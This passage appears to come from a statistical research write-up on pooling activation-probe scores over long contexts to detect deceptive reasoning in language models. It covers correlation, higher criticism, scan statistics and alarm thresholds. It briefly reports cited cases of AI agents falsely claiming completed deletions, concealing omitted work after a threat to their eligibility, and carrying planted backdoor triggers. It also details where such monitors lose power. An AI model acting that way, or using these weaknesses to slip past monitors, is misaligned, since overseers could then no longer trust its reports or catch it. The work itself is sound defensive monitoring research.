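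These results concern whole activation vectors. A probe reads a single direction, whose correlation between tokens could be higher or lower than the average over all directions. Features that carry meaning tend to change more slowly than those that track individual words, so the correlation could well be above average for a probe that detects something as abstract as intent to deceive.

There appear to be no published autocorrelations of probe scores. *Don't Ask* (2026) has the nearest result, a comparison of each probe's score on the formatting token that opens a response with its score on the response's text. In 23 of 32 model-concept pairs, the opening score correlated more strongly with the same probe's score on the text than with any other probe's. Scores at different positions in a response therefore share something specific to the concept, but the comparison does not measure how quickly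 the correlation fades with distance between tokens.

### Measuring the correlation

A developer can measure the correlation on benign contexts in two ways. The *autocorrelation* at lag k is the average product of two scores that lie k tokens apart:

R(k) = average of Xᵢ · Xᵢ₊ₖ over benign contexts.

The scores must stay standardised against the whole benign sample. Subtracting each context's own mean first would remove any shift that its tokens share, and the estimate would miss the most harmful kind of correlation.

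The other measurement is the variance of the context means. It follows from the autocorrelation,

Var(mean) = (1/N) · [1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/N) · R(k)], summed over k from 1 to N − 1,

but measuring it directly is safer. A correlation too small to see at any one lag can dominate the sum when there are 100,000 lags. With 200 benign contexts of the same length, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 10%.

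Repeating the measurement at several context lengths shows how far the correlation extends. The table gives the standard deviation of the mean for four invented kinds of correlation. For case C, it also gives the power of a sum test with a correctly adjusted 5% critical value.

| Correlation between benign scores | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Sum test in case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
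| None | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0032 | 94% |
| 0.8 between neighbours, 0.8ᵏ at lag k | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.0095 | 28% |
| 0.2/√k at lag k | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.041 | 8% |
| 0.01 between all pairs | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 6% |

When correlation is short-range, the standard deviation of the mean falls by a factor of √10 for each tenfold increase in length. With a shared shift, it never falls below a fixed level. Slowly fading correlation lies between these cases, and a developer who looked only at neighbouring tokens would badly underestimate its effect. In the third row, neighbours have a correlation of only 0.2, but the mean varies 13 times as much as it would with independent scores.

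Cagnetta and Acevedo used shuffling to separate the two sources of similarity, and the same method works for probe scores. Shuffling the tokens within each context removes any correlation that depends on distance. The correlation that remains comes from the level that the context's tokens share.

### A shift shared by the whole context

The simplest model of a shared level adds one random number to every token in a context:

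Xᵢ = √γ · W + √(1 − γ) · Zᵢ.

Here W is the same for all tokens, the Zᵢ are independent, W and the Zᵢ are all standard normal, and γ is the correlation between any two tokens. With γ = 0.01, one token's score explains a ten-thousandth of the variance of another's. But averaging over tokens doesn't reduce W, so the mean of 100,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the 0.003 it would have if the tokens were independent. The signal in case C moves that mean by 0.01, a tenth of a standard deviation. If the developer kept the critical value for independent tokens, the sum test would flag 48% of benign contexts.

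The shared shift is negligible in the sum test only if γ is well below 1/N, which is 0.00001 for a context of 100,000 tokens. No developer could guarantee a γ that small across different subjects and writing styles.

Subtracting the context's median removes W. Like subtracting the mean, this loses almost nothing in cases A and B but removes nearly all of the signal's effect on the mean in case C.

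Kotekal and Gao (2021), in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, worked out what any test can achieve in this model. Their method splits the scores into the context's mean and the deviations from that mean, then studies each part separately. Three of their results matter for token scores:

- With fewer than √N signal tokens, the shared shift does no harm and can even help. Once it has gone, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, a signal of strength 2.5 counts as one of 3.5.
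- With more than √N signal tokens but far fewer than N, a weak or moderate shared shift does not change the order of magnitude of the faintest detectable signal. However, their model allows signals to lower scores as well as raise them, so even with independent tokens the mean is of little use there.
- When nearly every token carries the signal, the deviations contain little evidence of it, and a test has to rely on the noisy mean.

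A probe's signals only raise scores, so in case C a shared shift does remove evidence. For 2,000 signal tokens, the smallest detectable signal shift rises from about 0.16 to about 0.40, the same boundary as for signals that may raise or lower scores. The actual signal shift of 0.5 is still above this, but at 100,000 tokens the remaining evidence is that the histogram is about one standard error too wide. If every token carried the signal and γ were 0.01, the sum test would need a signal shift of about 0.25 to catch 80% of such contexts, compared with 0.008 for independent tokens.

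A long session may contain many documents and tool outputs, each with its own shift shared by all its tokens. These separate shifts reduce the sum test's power less than a single shift across the whole session would, because they partly cancel. With 100 equal segments and a correlation of 0.01 within each, the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.0105, and the sum test's power in case C is 24%. Subtracting a separate median from each segment would protect the tests for sparse signals from these local shifts, but it would also hide a signal that filled most of a segment.

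### Correlation over short distances

Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of Higher Criticism under Strong Dependence*, report that short-range correlation does not change the main features of HC, a result they credit to Delaigle and Hall. The result holds because scores become nearly independent at high cut-offs. If two normal scores have any fixed correlation below 1, the probability that one exceeds a cut-off, given that the other does, falls to zero as the cut-off rises. The most useful cut-offs for a sparse signal rise with N, so in long enough contexts the correlation hardly matters at those cut-offs.

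At 100,000 tokens, correlation still has some effect, mostly at low cut-offs. If the correlation at lag k is 0.8ᵏ, the standard deviation of the number of benign tokens above a cut-off of 3.5 is about 1.3 times what it would be with independent scores. This reduces the excess in case B from 4.9 standard deviations to about 3.8. At a cut-off of 0.75, the standard deviation is 2.4 times what it would be with independent scores, so about 9% of benign contexts would exceed the trimmed test's 5% critical value of 3.30 there, before counting false alarms at other cut-offs.

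The developer can fix most of this by recalculating the critical value from correlated data, for example by resampling whole benign contexts, and by restricting the search to small p-values. The max test needs neither change to keep its false positive rate down. Positive correlation between normally distributed scores makes the highest one lower on average, so a critical value calculated for independent tokens is conservative.

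### Correlation over long distances

For long-range correlation, Hall and Jin studied noise in which the correlation starts near 1 and falls to zero only after about N^κ tokens, with κ between 0 and 1. Scores in a stretch of that length tend to cross a cut-off together, so HC behaves roughly as if all the tokens in each block of N^κ had the same score.

In a context of 100,000 tokens with κ = 0.4, each block has 100 tokens, so HC has the equivalent of 1,000 independent scores. The critical value must grow by a factor of about N^(κ/2), which is 10 here. To be as detectable as before, the signal must fill about as many 100-token blocks as the number of tokens it would have needed in a context of 1,000 independent scores.

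Their simulations show how much correlation can weaken detection. With κ = 0.4, they hid about 450 signals of strength 2.6 among 65,536 scores. If the noise were independent, the number of scores above 3.5 would be about 20 standard deviations higher than expected from noise alone, and HC would almost always detect the signal. With correlated noise, HC missed it in 41% of runs. The miss rate fell to 2% when they increased the length sixteenfold and scaled the signal to match.

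The max test is more robust. Hall and Jin proved that it keeps its detection boundary under any correlation between nearby normal scores, as long as scores more than N^β/3 positions apart are nearly uncorrelated. Since N^β is N/m, this distance is a third of the average gap between signal tokens. It is about 11,000 tokens in case A and 220 in case B. A shared shift over the whole context violates the condition, but subtracting the median removes the shift.

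Very strong correlation between neighbours also makes it possible to test for jumps between them. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.98, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so an isolated signal token that shifts by 2.5 causes a jump of more than 12 standard deviations. Hall and Jin proved that a test based on the largest such jump can find far weaker and rarer signals than HC can. The test requires noise that changes very smoothly between measurements, as in the telescope images they had in mind. Probe scores are unlikely to be that smooth, because the word changes from one token to the next.

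### Innovated higher criticism

Ordinary HC gives the same result if someone shuffles the tokens, so it cannot make use of the correlation. In 2010, Hall and Jin proposed *innovated higher criticism*, which does. It first *whitens* the scores, meaning that it transforms them so that the benign noise is no longer correlated:

1. Estimate from benign contexts how each score depends on the scores before it.
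2. Replace each score with its prediction error, the difference between the score and its best prediction from earlier tokens. Divide by the standard deviation of that error.
3. A signal token also disturbs the predictions for the next few tokens. At every position, combine the errors over a short stretch, using the pattern that a lone signal there would produce as weights. Hall and Jin suggest a stretch of about log N tokens, which is 12 at 100,000.
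4. Convert the combined scores to p-values and apply HC, with a critical value from simulation, because the combined scores overlap and are correlated again.

In the simplest case, each benign score depends only on the previous one. This is a *first-order autoregressive* process, with correlation φ between neighbouring scores and φᵏ between scores k tokens apart. The prediction error in step 2 is then (Xᵢ − φXᵢ₋₁)/√(1 − φ²). With φ = 0.8, a lone signal of strength τ shifts this error by 1.67τ at its own token and by −1.33τ at the next. Combining the two shifts gives an effective strength of 2.13τ.

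The signal grows because the neighbours reveal most of the noise at its position. Hall and Jin proved that, when correlation fades reasonably fast and has the same pattern everywhere in the context, the detection boundary becomes

r = ρ*(β)/C(f), with C(f) = (1/2π) ∫ dθ/f(θ), integrated from −π to π.

Here ρ*(β) is the boundary for independent scores. The function f is the *spectral density*, which describes how the noise variance divides between slow and fast fluctuations and equals 1 everywhere for independent scores. The quantity 1/C(f) is the share of a score's variance that remains after predicting it from all the scores before and after it. Because C(f) is at least 1, correlation makes isolated signals easier to find, provided the test uses the correlation. In the autoregressive case with φ = 0.8, C(f) is 4.6, and the faintest detectable shift falls from 3.3 to about 1.6 in case A and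 from 1.2 to about 0.6 in case B.

In their simulations, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.4 and more distant scores had none. Innovated HC did much better than ordinary HC, even in short sequences. They measured the false positive rate plus the miss rate at the best threshold. With 500 scores, this sum was 0.20 for ordinary HC and 0.03 for innovated HC. With 2,500 scores, it was 0.10 for ordinary HC and 0.002 for innovated HC.

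### When the signal is as persistent as the noise

The gain depends on signal tokens standing alone. Deceptive reasoning probably takes up phrases or sentences, so a probe that detects it should respond at several tokens in a row. Hall and Jin also give the boundary for signals in runs of a fixed shape:

r = ρ*(β)/C(f, g), with C(f, g) = (1/2π) ∫ |g(θ)|²/f(θ) dθ.

Here g describes the shape of the run, and β now measures the rarity of runs instead of tokens. They did not publish the autoregressive case, but their formula gives a simple answer for it. For a flat run of K signal tokens, |g|² averages K over all θ, and its average product with cos θ is K − 1. Substituting the spectral density of the autoregressive process gives

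C = [K(1 − φ)² + 2φ]/(1 − φ²).

With independent noise, φ is 0 and C equals K. A larger C means an easier problem, and the table shows where correlation helps or hurts.

| Length of run, K | C, independent noise | C, φ = 0.5 | C, φ = 0.8 | C, φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 19.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
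| 50 | 50 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 20.8 |

Correlation makes runs shorter than K = 1/(1 − φ) tokens easier to detect and longer runs harder. This crossover, found by setting C equal to K, is 2 tokens at φ = 0.5, 5 at φ = 0.8 and 20 at φ = 0.95. At φ = 0.8, C is 4.6 for a single token, compared with 1 under independent noise. For a run of ten tokens, C is 5.6 compared with 10, so detection needs a shift about a third larger than under independent noise.

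A long run is harder to find because it looks like ordinary drift in the noise. After whitening at φ = 0.8, the first token of a run shifts by 1.67τ, each later token in the run by only 0.33τ, and the token after the run by −1.33τ. C is the sum of the squares of these shifts (with τ = 1), so for a run of ten tokens the two edges account for 4.6 of the total of 5.6. A signal that built up gradually would be even harder to find because it would lack sharp edges.

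Benign scores are correlated because features of the activations persist over many tokens, and a feature that represents deceptive intent would probably persist too. Probe signals may therefore come in runs near or beyond the crossover length, where the gain from correlation that Hall and Jin found disappears. Whitening is still the right first step if the noise follows the model, because the formula assumes whitening. But the test also requires knowing the shape of the run. Averaging over windows of several lengths avoids that requirement, and Kou and Walther built a version of HC that does this for independent noise.

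### What whitening needs

Whitening works as intended if the correlation is known, stays the same throughout the context, and describes all the dependence between scores. The last condition requires the scores to be close to jointly normal.

The correlation can be learned from benign text. Hall and Jin estimate that errors in the learned correlation become negligible once the benign record is much longer than N^(2−β) = N·m tokens. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this threshold is 300,000 tokens for case A and 15 million for case B. Those are realistic amounts of data, but the estimate assumes that the benign record and the new context have the same correlation.

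That assumption is doubtful. Lubana and colleagues found that the autocorrelation of activations changed noticeably with position in the text. Even a moderate mismatch has large effects in the tail. Suppose the developer whitens with φ = 0.8, but the scores in one context have φ = 0.7. The whitened scores then have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. About 44 benign tokens in 100,000 will exceed 4, instead of the expected 3, and HC will raise a false alarm. If the true φ is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.75, and the monitor loses power because a nominal cut-off of 4 is effectively 5.4.

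Abrupt changes in the benign level also cause false alarms. If it rises by 2 where one document ends and another begins, whitening at φ = 0.8 turns the step into a spike of 3.3. A session with many tool calls could contain thousands of such boundaries. Scores can also be uncorrelated without being independent, for example when they vary much more in some passages than in others. Extreme values then still cluster, and HC still underestimates how much their number varies.

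A developer can limit these failures by whitening the benign contexts with the same filter and ranking each whitened token against them. If the new text resembles the benign sample, the individual p-values are correct on average, even with a badly estimated φ. The critical value should also come from whitened benign contexts, since some correlation will remain. A poor filter then mainly reduces power. A simple filter with one or two coefficients is probably better than a detailed one fitted to thousands of lags, because it has fewer coefficients that could be wrong for unfamiliar text.

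### Generalised higher criticism

*Generalised higher criticism* leaves the scores alone and corrects the comparison instead. Statistical geneticists devised it for sets of neighbouring gene variants, which people tend to inherit together. At each cut-off t, it divides the excess by the standard deviation that the count really has under the known correlation. With p for the probability that one benign score exceeds t, the variance is

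Np(1 − p) + Σ [P(Xᵢ > t and Xⱼ > t) − p²], summed over all ordered pairs of different tokens.

The first term is the same as in ordinary HC. At 100,000 tokens the sum has about ten billion terms, but if the correlation depends only on the distance between tokens (the lag), one calculation per lag is enough.

If the scores are jointly normal and the developer knows their correlation, the corrected excess has a standard deviation of 1 under the null at every cut-off. Critical values calculated from the same correlation then give the intended false positive rate at any length, without relying on a limit. With a wrong correlation, this guarantee is lost. The effect of a shared shift with γ = 0.01 in a context of 100,000 tokens looks like this:

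| Cut-off | Standard deviation of benign count, independent | With γ = 0.01 | Excess in case B, independent | With γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25 | 180 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 47 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | 4.8 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

The correction nearly eliminates the low cut-offs, where the shared shift would otherwise cause false alarms, and leaves the highest ones almost unchanged. The test still has a good chance of detecting case B, but with fewer useful cut-offs. Subtracting the median would work better here because it removes the shared noise and restores the original excess at every cut-off. Generalised HC is more useful when a developer can measure the correlation but not remove it.

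### The Cauchy combination test

A developer who doesn't know the correlation can use the *Cauchy combination test*, which Liu and Xie (2018) introduced in *Cauchy combination test*. It transforms each p-value and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, the statistic is

T = (1/N) · Σ tan(π(½ − pᵢ)).

A p-value of one half adds zero to the average, and a very small p-value p adds about 1/(πpN). If a p-value is uniform, its transformed value follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution, and so does the average when all the tokens have identical scores. The critical value for a 5% false positive rate is therefore the same, 6.31, for independent and perfectly correlated tokens.

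Liu and Xie proved that the Cauchy curve also approximates the upper tail well between these extremes, under arbitrary dependence. The approximation is best at very small false positive rates, which a monitor needs. Long, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, showed that the approximation holds under weaker assumptions than the original proof required. Each p-value must still be correct on its own, so the test doesn't protect against a benign sample that doesn't match the context.

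The drawback is that the test behaves much like the max test. A token can trigger it alone at the 5% level only if its p-value is about 5 in 10 million or lower, which corresponds to a score of 4.89. Several slightly lower scores can trigger it together, which helps in case B. With independent tokens, its power is about 90% in case A, roughly 85% in case B and 6% in case C, compared with 91%, 74% and 6% for the max test. This agrees with the theory. Liu and Xie proved that the test is optimal in the limit for very sparse signals. Long and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, its power is at least that of a test on the smallest p-value as the number of p-values grows.

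Unusually low scores can cancel out a signal, because a p-value close to 1 makes a large negative contribution to T. A benign token at −5 subtracts about 11, enough to cancel a signal token at +5. With conformal p-values, a token that scores below every benign token in the sample gets a p-value of exactly 1, which contributes minus infinity, so the monitor could never flag that context. The developer has to cap the p-values somewhat below 1, which slightly raises T in every context. A cap of 0.99, for example, limits the largest negative contribution of a single token to about 0.0003.

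## Signals that come in runs of tokens

The maximum, the sum and higher criticism don't depend on where in a context the high scores fall. But a model's deceptive planning may fill a whole sentence, so the signal tokens may be next to each other. Averaging over short stretches can then reveal a signal too weak to show at any single token. With independent noise, tests on single tokens almost never detect 16 consecutive signal tokens of strength 1.5 in a 100,000-token context, while a test on 16-token averages detects them about nine times in ten. Correlation between neighbouring benign scores can remove most of this advantage.

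### How signal tokens are arranged

A probe could respond at isolated words, throughout a sentence, or in passages many turns apart. There is little direct evidence about which of these patterns to expect, and the pattern probably depends on the kind of misbehaviour.

*AgentDecept* followed agents through tasks that averaged 16 turns and recorded the turn of each misleading report. Its judges agreed on the type of 414 deceptive sessions, and 343 of those were falsification, an explicit false claim about a fact, action or result. In one such session, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota during an email clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A claim like that takes up a phrase or a sentence, so its signal tokens would probably form one short run.

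Concealment is harder to locate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped removing songs from a playlist after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and reported only the songs it had added. Such a report can conceal an omission even if every sentence in it is true. A probe might respond where the model decides to leave something out, where it writes the report, or not at all. Other schemes, such as the split bank transfers that Yang and colleagues used to test monitors, would produce several short runs of tokens far apart.

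The most direct evidence on where the signal appears comes from *Ulterior Motives*, which found it early in hidden reasoning, but in a model with only 124 million parameters and six hidden reasoning steps. One planted trigger made the hidden reasoning immoral while the answer stayed moral, and a second trigger let the immoral answer through. Probes trained on cases with both triggers then had to detect immoral reasoning behind moral answers, and their AUROC fell from 0.951 at the first hidden step to 0.651 at the sixth. In the training comparison, where immoral reasoning did lead to immoral answers, AUROC was still 0.943 at the sixth step, so the signal faded mainly when the answer was going to be moral.

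Six steps in a tiny model with a planted backdoor suggest that a signal may not stay equally strong throughout a run of tokens, but they are weak evidence about a context of 100,000 tokens.

### The scan statistic

The standard test for a run is the *scan statistic*. It slides a window of L tokens along the context and computes a standardised score at each position:

Wᵢ = (Xᵢ + Xᵢ₊₁ + … + Xᵢ₊L₋₁)/√L.

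The test flags the context if the largest window score exceeds a critical value. With independent noise, a benign window score follows the standard normal distribution. A run of L signal tokens that exactly fills the window raises its score by τ√L, because the total signal grows in proportion to L and the noise only in proportion to √L.

To find out how large τ√L has to be, cut the context into N/L windows that do not overlap. Their benign scores are independent, and the largest of N/L independent normal scores is close to √(2 log(N/L)). Sliding the window to every position in between adds fewer chances for a high score than one might expect, since a window that moves by one token keeps all but one of its tokens. In long contexts, the run is therefore detectable when

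τ√L > √(2 log(N/L)).

*Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) shows that no test can reliably find a noticeably weaker run if its position is unknown.

For a run of 16 tokens in 100,000, the right-hand side is 4.2, so the faintest detectable shift is about 1.05. The critical value at a 5% false positive rate is higher, about 4.8, because the sliding windows add some chances for a false positive. The next table gives the shift at which each test catches 80% of contexts that contain a single run, at 100,000 tokens and a 5% false positive rate.

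| Length of run | Scan with a matching window | Max test on single tokens | Sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | about 790 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

A run of 16 tokens with τ = 1.5 has an expected window score of 1.5 × √16 = 6.0, and the scan detects it about 91% of the time. The max test detects it 5.5% of the time and the sum test 5.8%, barely more than the false positive rate. Higher criticism does no better, because 16 tokens of this strength raise the number of tokens above any cut-off by at most about 0.1 standard deviations.

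Clustering would also make the signals in the invented cases easier to detect. If the 150 signal tokens of case B formed ten runs of 15, each run would have a window score of 9.7, and the scan would almost always find them. If the 2,000 signal tokens of case C formed 20 passages of 100, each passage would score 5.0. A scan would then catch nearly every such context even at a million tokens, where the sum test catches only 26%.

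Averaging also protects against odd tokens. A benign token that scores 7 adds only 1.75 to the score of a 16-token window.

### When neighbouring scores are correlated

All these figures assume independent noise. If benign scores have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ at a distance of k tokens, the variance of a 16-token sum is 6.6 times as large as with independent scores. The standard deviation of the window score is 2.56 instead of 1, and dividing by it reduces the score of the 16-token run from 6.0 to 2.3, far too low to stand out among thousands of windows.

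By contrast, if a monitor kept dividing by √L, about 3% of benign windows would exceed the critical value of 4.8. That is roughly 200 of the 6,250 non-overlapping windows in a context, so the monitor would flag practically every context, including benign ones.

With this correlation, a run at τ = 1.5 has to be about 140 tokens long to reach a window score of 6.0. Whitening the scores and matching the filter to the run, as Hall and Jin propose, raises the score of the 16-token run from 2.3 to 3.7, but that is usually not enough to detect it.

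Benign text also produces runs of high scores. If the tokens in a harmless 100-token paragraph about tax fraud score 0.5 too high on average, the paragraph's window score is 5.0 under the independent model, the same as each passage in clustered case C. Ranking each window against benign windows of the same length from similar text keeps false positives down, but a misaligned passage must then stand out from ordinary changes of subject as well as from token noise.

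Long windows are also more sensitive to a shift in every token's score across the context. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.4 to the score of a 16-token window and 3.2 to that of a 1,000-token window. Subtracting the context's median token score before computing window scores avoids this.

### Choosing the window length

A developer rarely knows how long a run will be. If the window is shorter than the run, it misses some of the signal, and if it is longer, it takes in benign tokens. With independent noise, both errors multiply the window score by the same factor:

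√(shorter length / longer length).

A window half or twice the right length keeps 71% of the score, and one a quarter or four times the right length keeps 50%. For the 16-token run, windows of 8 or 32 tokens reduce the score from 6.0 to 4.2 and the power from 91% to roughly 60%. Windows of 4 or 64 tokens reduce the power to about a quarter.

The exact length matters less if the signal fades along the run. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROCs in *Ulterior Motives* would correspond to shifts of 2.3 standard deviations at the first hidden step and 0.5 at the sixth. If the noise at the six steps were also independent, the shift would be 2.3 for the first step alone, 3.4 for the first three together, and only 3.5 for all six, because the last three add almost as much noise as signal.

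### Scanning many lengths at once

Chan and Walther showed that a scan that tries every window length and takes the largest score loses power on long runs. A context of N tokens contains N separate windows of one token but only 100 separate windows of N/100 tokens. When there is no signal, the largest score therefore nearly always comes from a short window, so short windows determine the critical value. As a result, the scan needs a window score of about √(2 log N) to detect a run of any length. At 100,000 tokens that is 4.8, although 3.0 would be enough for a run of 1,000 tokens.

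They correct this by subtracting a penalty from each window score before taking the maximum:

√(2 log(eN/L)), where e is 2.718.

In a context of 100,000 tokens, the penalty is 5.0 for a single token, 4.4 for a run of 16 and 3.3 for a run of 1,000. The 16-token run with a score of 6.0 exceeds its penalty by 1.6. To be equally surprising, a single token would need a score of 6.6 and a run of 1,000 tokens would need 4.9.

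The formula depends on normal, independent noise. *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics* (Walther, 2010) describes a method for finding clusters of disease on a map that needs no such formula. It groups windows by size and uses simulation to find a critical value for each group. The version for sequences splits the false positive rate unevenly among the groups. At 100,000 tokens there would be 15 groups, with about 15% of the false positives for the longest windows and 3% for the shortest. A developer using a probe could take the critical values from benign contexts instead of simulated noise.

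Chan and Walther compared the methods on sequences of 10,000 scores, each with one run whose expected window score was 4.0. They used a 5% false positive rate and tested for unusually low runs as well as high ones.

| Length of run | Plain scan | Penalised scan | Separate critical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 37% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 72% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 89% | 86% |

The correction loses almost no power at 100 tokens and more than doubles it at 5,000. Averaging exp(W²/2), the likelihood ratio for each window, over windows did about as well as the two corrected scans. A monitor should count negative window scores as zero in that average, because an unusually honest-looking passage should not raise an alarm.

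A context of 100,000 tokens has about five billion possible windows, too many to score routinely. *Near-Optimal Detection of Geometric Objects by Fast Multiscale Methods* (Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo, 2005) starts with only the *dyadic* windows, which have lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and start at multiples of their own length. There are about 200,000, and each longer window's sum is the total of two shorter windows' sums, so computing them all takes about 100,000 additions. Any run contains a dyadic window at least roughly a quarter of its length, which retains about half of its score. The algorithm picks out the promising dyadic windows, extends them at both ends with shorter dyadic windows, and scores the results. Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo proved that this method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detection threshold for runs of unknown length in long sequences.

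A simpler design slides windows of eleven lengths, from 1 to 1,024 tokens in powers of two, and gives each length an eleventh of the false positive rate. Splitting the rate raises the critical value for 16-token windows from 4.8 to 5.25, which lowers the power for the example run from 91% to about 80%. Every run of up to 1,024 tokens is within a factor of √2 of a window length, so the mismatch lowers the score by at most 16%.

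### A running average

An *exponential moving average* does a similar job in one pass and stores only one number. After each token, the monitor updates

Aᵢ = λXᵢ + (1 − λ)Aᵢ₋₁.

The constant λ sets how quickly the average forgets old tokens. With independent noise, a benign average settles to a standard deviation of √(λ/(2 − λ)), and dividing by this gives a score comparable to a window score. At the end of a run of L signal tokens, its expected value is

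τ · (1 − (1 − λ)^L) · √((2 − λ)/λ).

For a run of L tokens, the best λ is about 1.26/L, which gives 90% of the score of a window matched to the run's length. For the 16-token run, λ = 0.08 gives a score of 5.4, compared with 6.0 for the matching window, and the power is about 75%.

In return, the average handles runs of unexpected length better than a fixed window does. With the same λ, a run of 4 tokens scores 1.4τ with the average and 1.0τ with a 16-token window, while a run of 64 tokens scores 4.9τ with the average and 4.0τ with the window. A monitor can keep several averages with different values of λ and raise an alarm while the model is still writing.

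### Several runs in one context

If a concerning thought returns many times, each run of tokens may be too faint for the scan to detect. Higher criticism (HC) can combine the evidence from these runs if it is applied to windows instead of individual tokens. The developer cuts the context into non-overlapping windows, computes a p-value for each, and applies trimmed HC to those p-values.

When 40 runs of 16 tokens at τ = 0.75 are scattered through 100,000 tokens, HC on single tokens usually misses them, because the excess is less than 1.5 standard deviations at every cut-off. The sum test catches 45% of such contexts. With 16-token windows, a run that exactly fills a window raises that window's score by 3.0. Of the 6,250 windows, about 1.5 benign ones should score above 3.5, and the 40 runs would add 12 more if each exactly filled a window.

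Real runs would not line up with the windows, and a run that straddles two windows splits its signal between them. If the 40 runs start at random points, they add only about five windows above 3.5, and the excess is 4.4 standard deviations instead of 10. In simulations by Donoho and Jin, the 5% critical value for 5,000 p-values was 3.22, so the test would still detect about 80% of these contexts.

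Placing a window at every token avoids this loss, but the windows are then far from independent, because one chance cluster of high scores raises several neighbouring windows together. Benign windows scoring above 3.5 come in groups of two or three, and the standard deviation of their number is about twice what it would be if windows were independent, as HC assumes. Uncorrected HC would count each group as several independent pieces of evidence and raise too many alarms.

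Hall and Jin faced the same overlap in innovated higher criticism and divided the HC statistic by √(2b − 1), where b is the number of positions combined. This factor is 5.6 for 16-token windows. Dividing by it keeps false alarms down but is stricter than necessary at high cut-offs. Another correction keeps only the highest window in each group and counts these peaks. In the example, a benign context has about 1.4 peaks above 4, and the 40 runs add about nine. With critical values from benign contexts, counting peaks should catch well over 90% of contexts with the 40 runs, slightly more than the 91% for a scan with 16-token windows.

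Using windows does not reduce the amount of benign text needed, which is still about 100 times the length of the context.

### Matching the test to the arrangement

The best unit of analysis depends on how the developer expects the signal tokens to fall.

| Expected arrangement | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| A few isolated words with high scores | Max test on single tokens |
| Many isolated words with moderate scores | HC or Berk–Jones on single tokens |
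| One sentence or passage, or a few | Scan over several window lengths |
| Many short runs, each too faint to detect alone | HC on windows, or on peaks |
| A slight slant across most of the context | Sum test |

Multi-token windows are poor at detecting isolated words. One signal token at τ = 5 raises the score of a 16-token window by only 1.25, so a scan also needs to include one-token windows or run alongside a single-token test.

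A developer who doesn't know the arrangement can run Berk–Jones on single tokens, the eleven-length scan and the sum test, giving each a third of the total false positive rate. With independent noise, this combination would still catch the 16-token run about three times in four. If neighbouring benign scores have a correlation of 0.8, none of the three tests would find that run reliably, and the scan is useful mainly for passages of a hundred tokens or more.

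## Setting the alarm threshold for whole contexts

A monitor needs a threshold that few benign contexts exceed, whatever statistic it computes. Textbook thresholds assume independent tokens, and on real text they can produce several times the intended number of false alarms. It is safer to run the finished monitor on whole benign contexts and set the threshold from their scores. This takes about 300 benign contexts for a false positive rate of 1 in 100, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

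### From token error rates to context error rates

Correct token p-values determine the average number of small p-values in a benign context, but not how much that number varies between contexts. About 1,000 of every 100,000 benign tokens should have a p-value below 0.01. If the tokens are independent, nearly every context of 100,000 tokens has between 940 and 1,060 of them. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.01, the average is still 1,000, but ordinary contexts range from about 560 to 1,630. A test that raises an alarm at 1,100 will flag a large share of these benign contexts, even though every token p-value is correct.

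*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds on the false positive rate for a whole session. If a benign session has n chances for a false alarm, each with probability p, the session's rate can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. With ten chances at 5% each, the rate is between 5% and 50%, and about 40% if the chances are independent. More data on single chances cannot narrow this range, so the developer has to measure the rate on whole sessions.

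### How thresholds change with length

The max test's threshold has to rise with the length of the context. With independent normal scores, 5% of benign 1,000-token contexts have a maximum above 3.88. In a benign context of a million tokens, about 51 tokens exceed 3.88 by chance, so a monitor that kept this threshold would flag practically every such context. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% for million-token contexts requires a threshold of about 5.32.

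Higher criticism (HC) and the standardised sum hardly have this problem when tokens are independent. A monitor that used trimmed HC's 1,000-token critical value on million-token contexts would flag roughly 8% of benign ones instead of 5%. The sum's critical value does not change at all. But a small shift shared by all the tokens in a context reverses the comparison, as these 5% critical values show:

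| Statistic | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max, independent tokens | 3.88 | 4.89 | 5.32 |
| Trimmed HC, independent tokens | 3.17 | 3.30 | about 3.35 |
| Standardised sum, independent tokens | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Max, correlation of 0.01 between all pairs | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Trimmed HC, same correlation | about 5 | about 42 | about 130 |
| Standardised sum, same correlation | 5.5 | 52 | 165 |

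Higher criticism (HC) and the sum both divide by a standard deviation that grows as √N. A shift shared by all the scores in a context changes the counts and the total in proportion to N. Dividing N by √N leaves √N, so the critical values grow as √N.

### Ranking a context against benign contexts

The developer can avoid modelling the correlation by treating each context as a single observation:

1. Fix the probe, the token nulls and the pooling rule.
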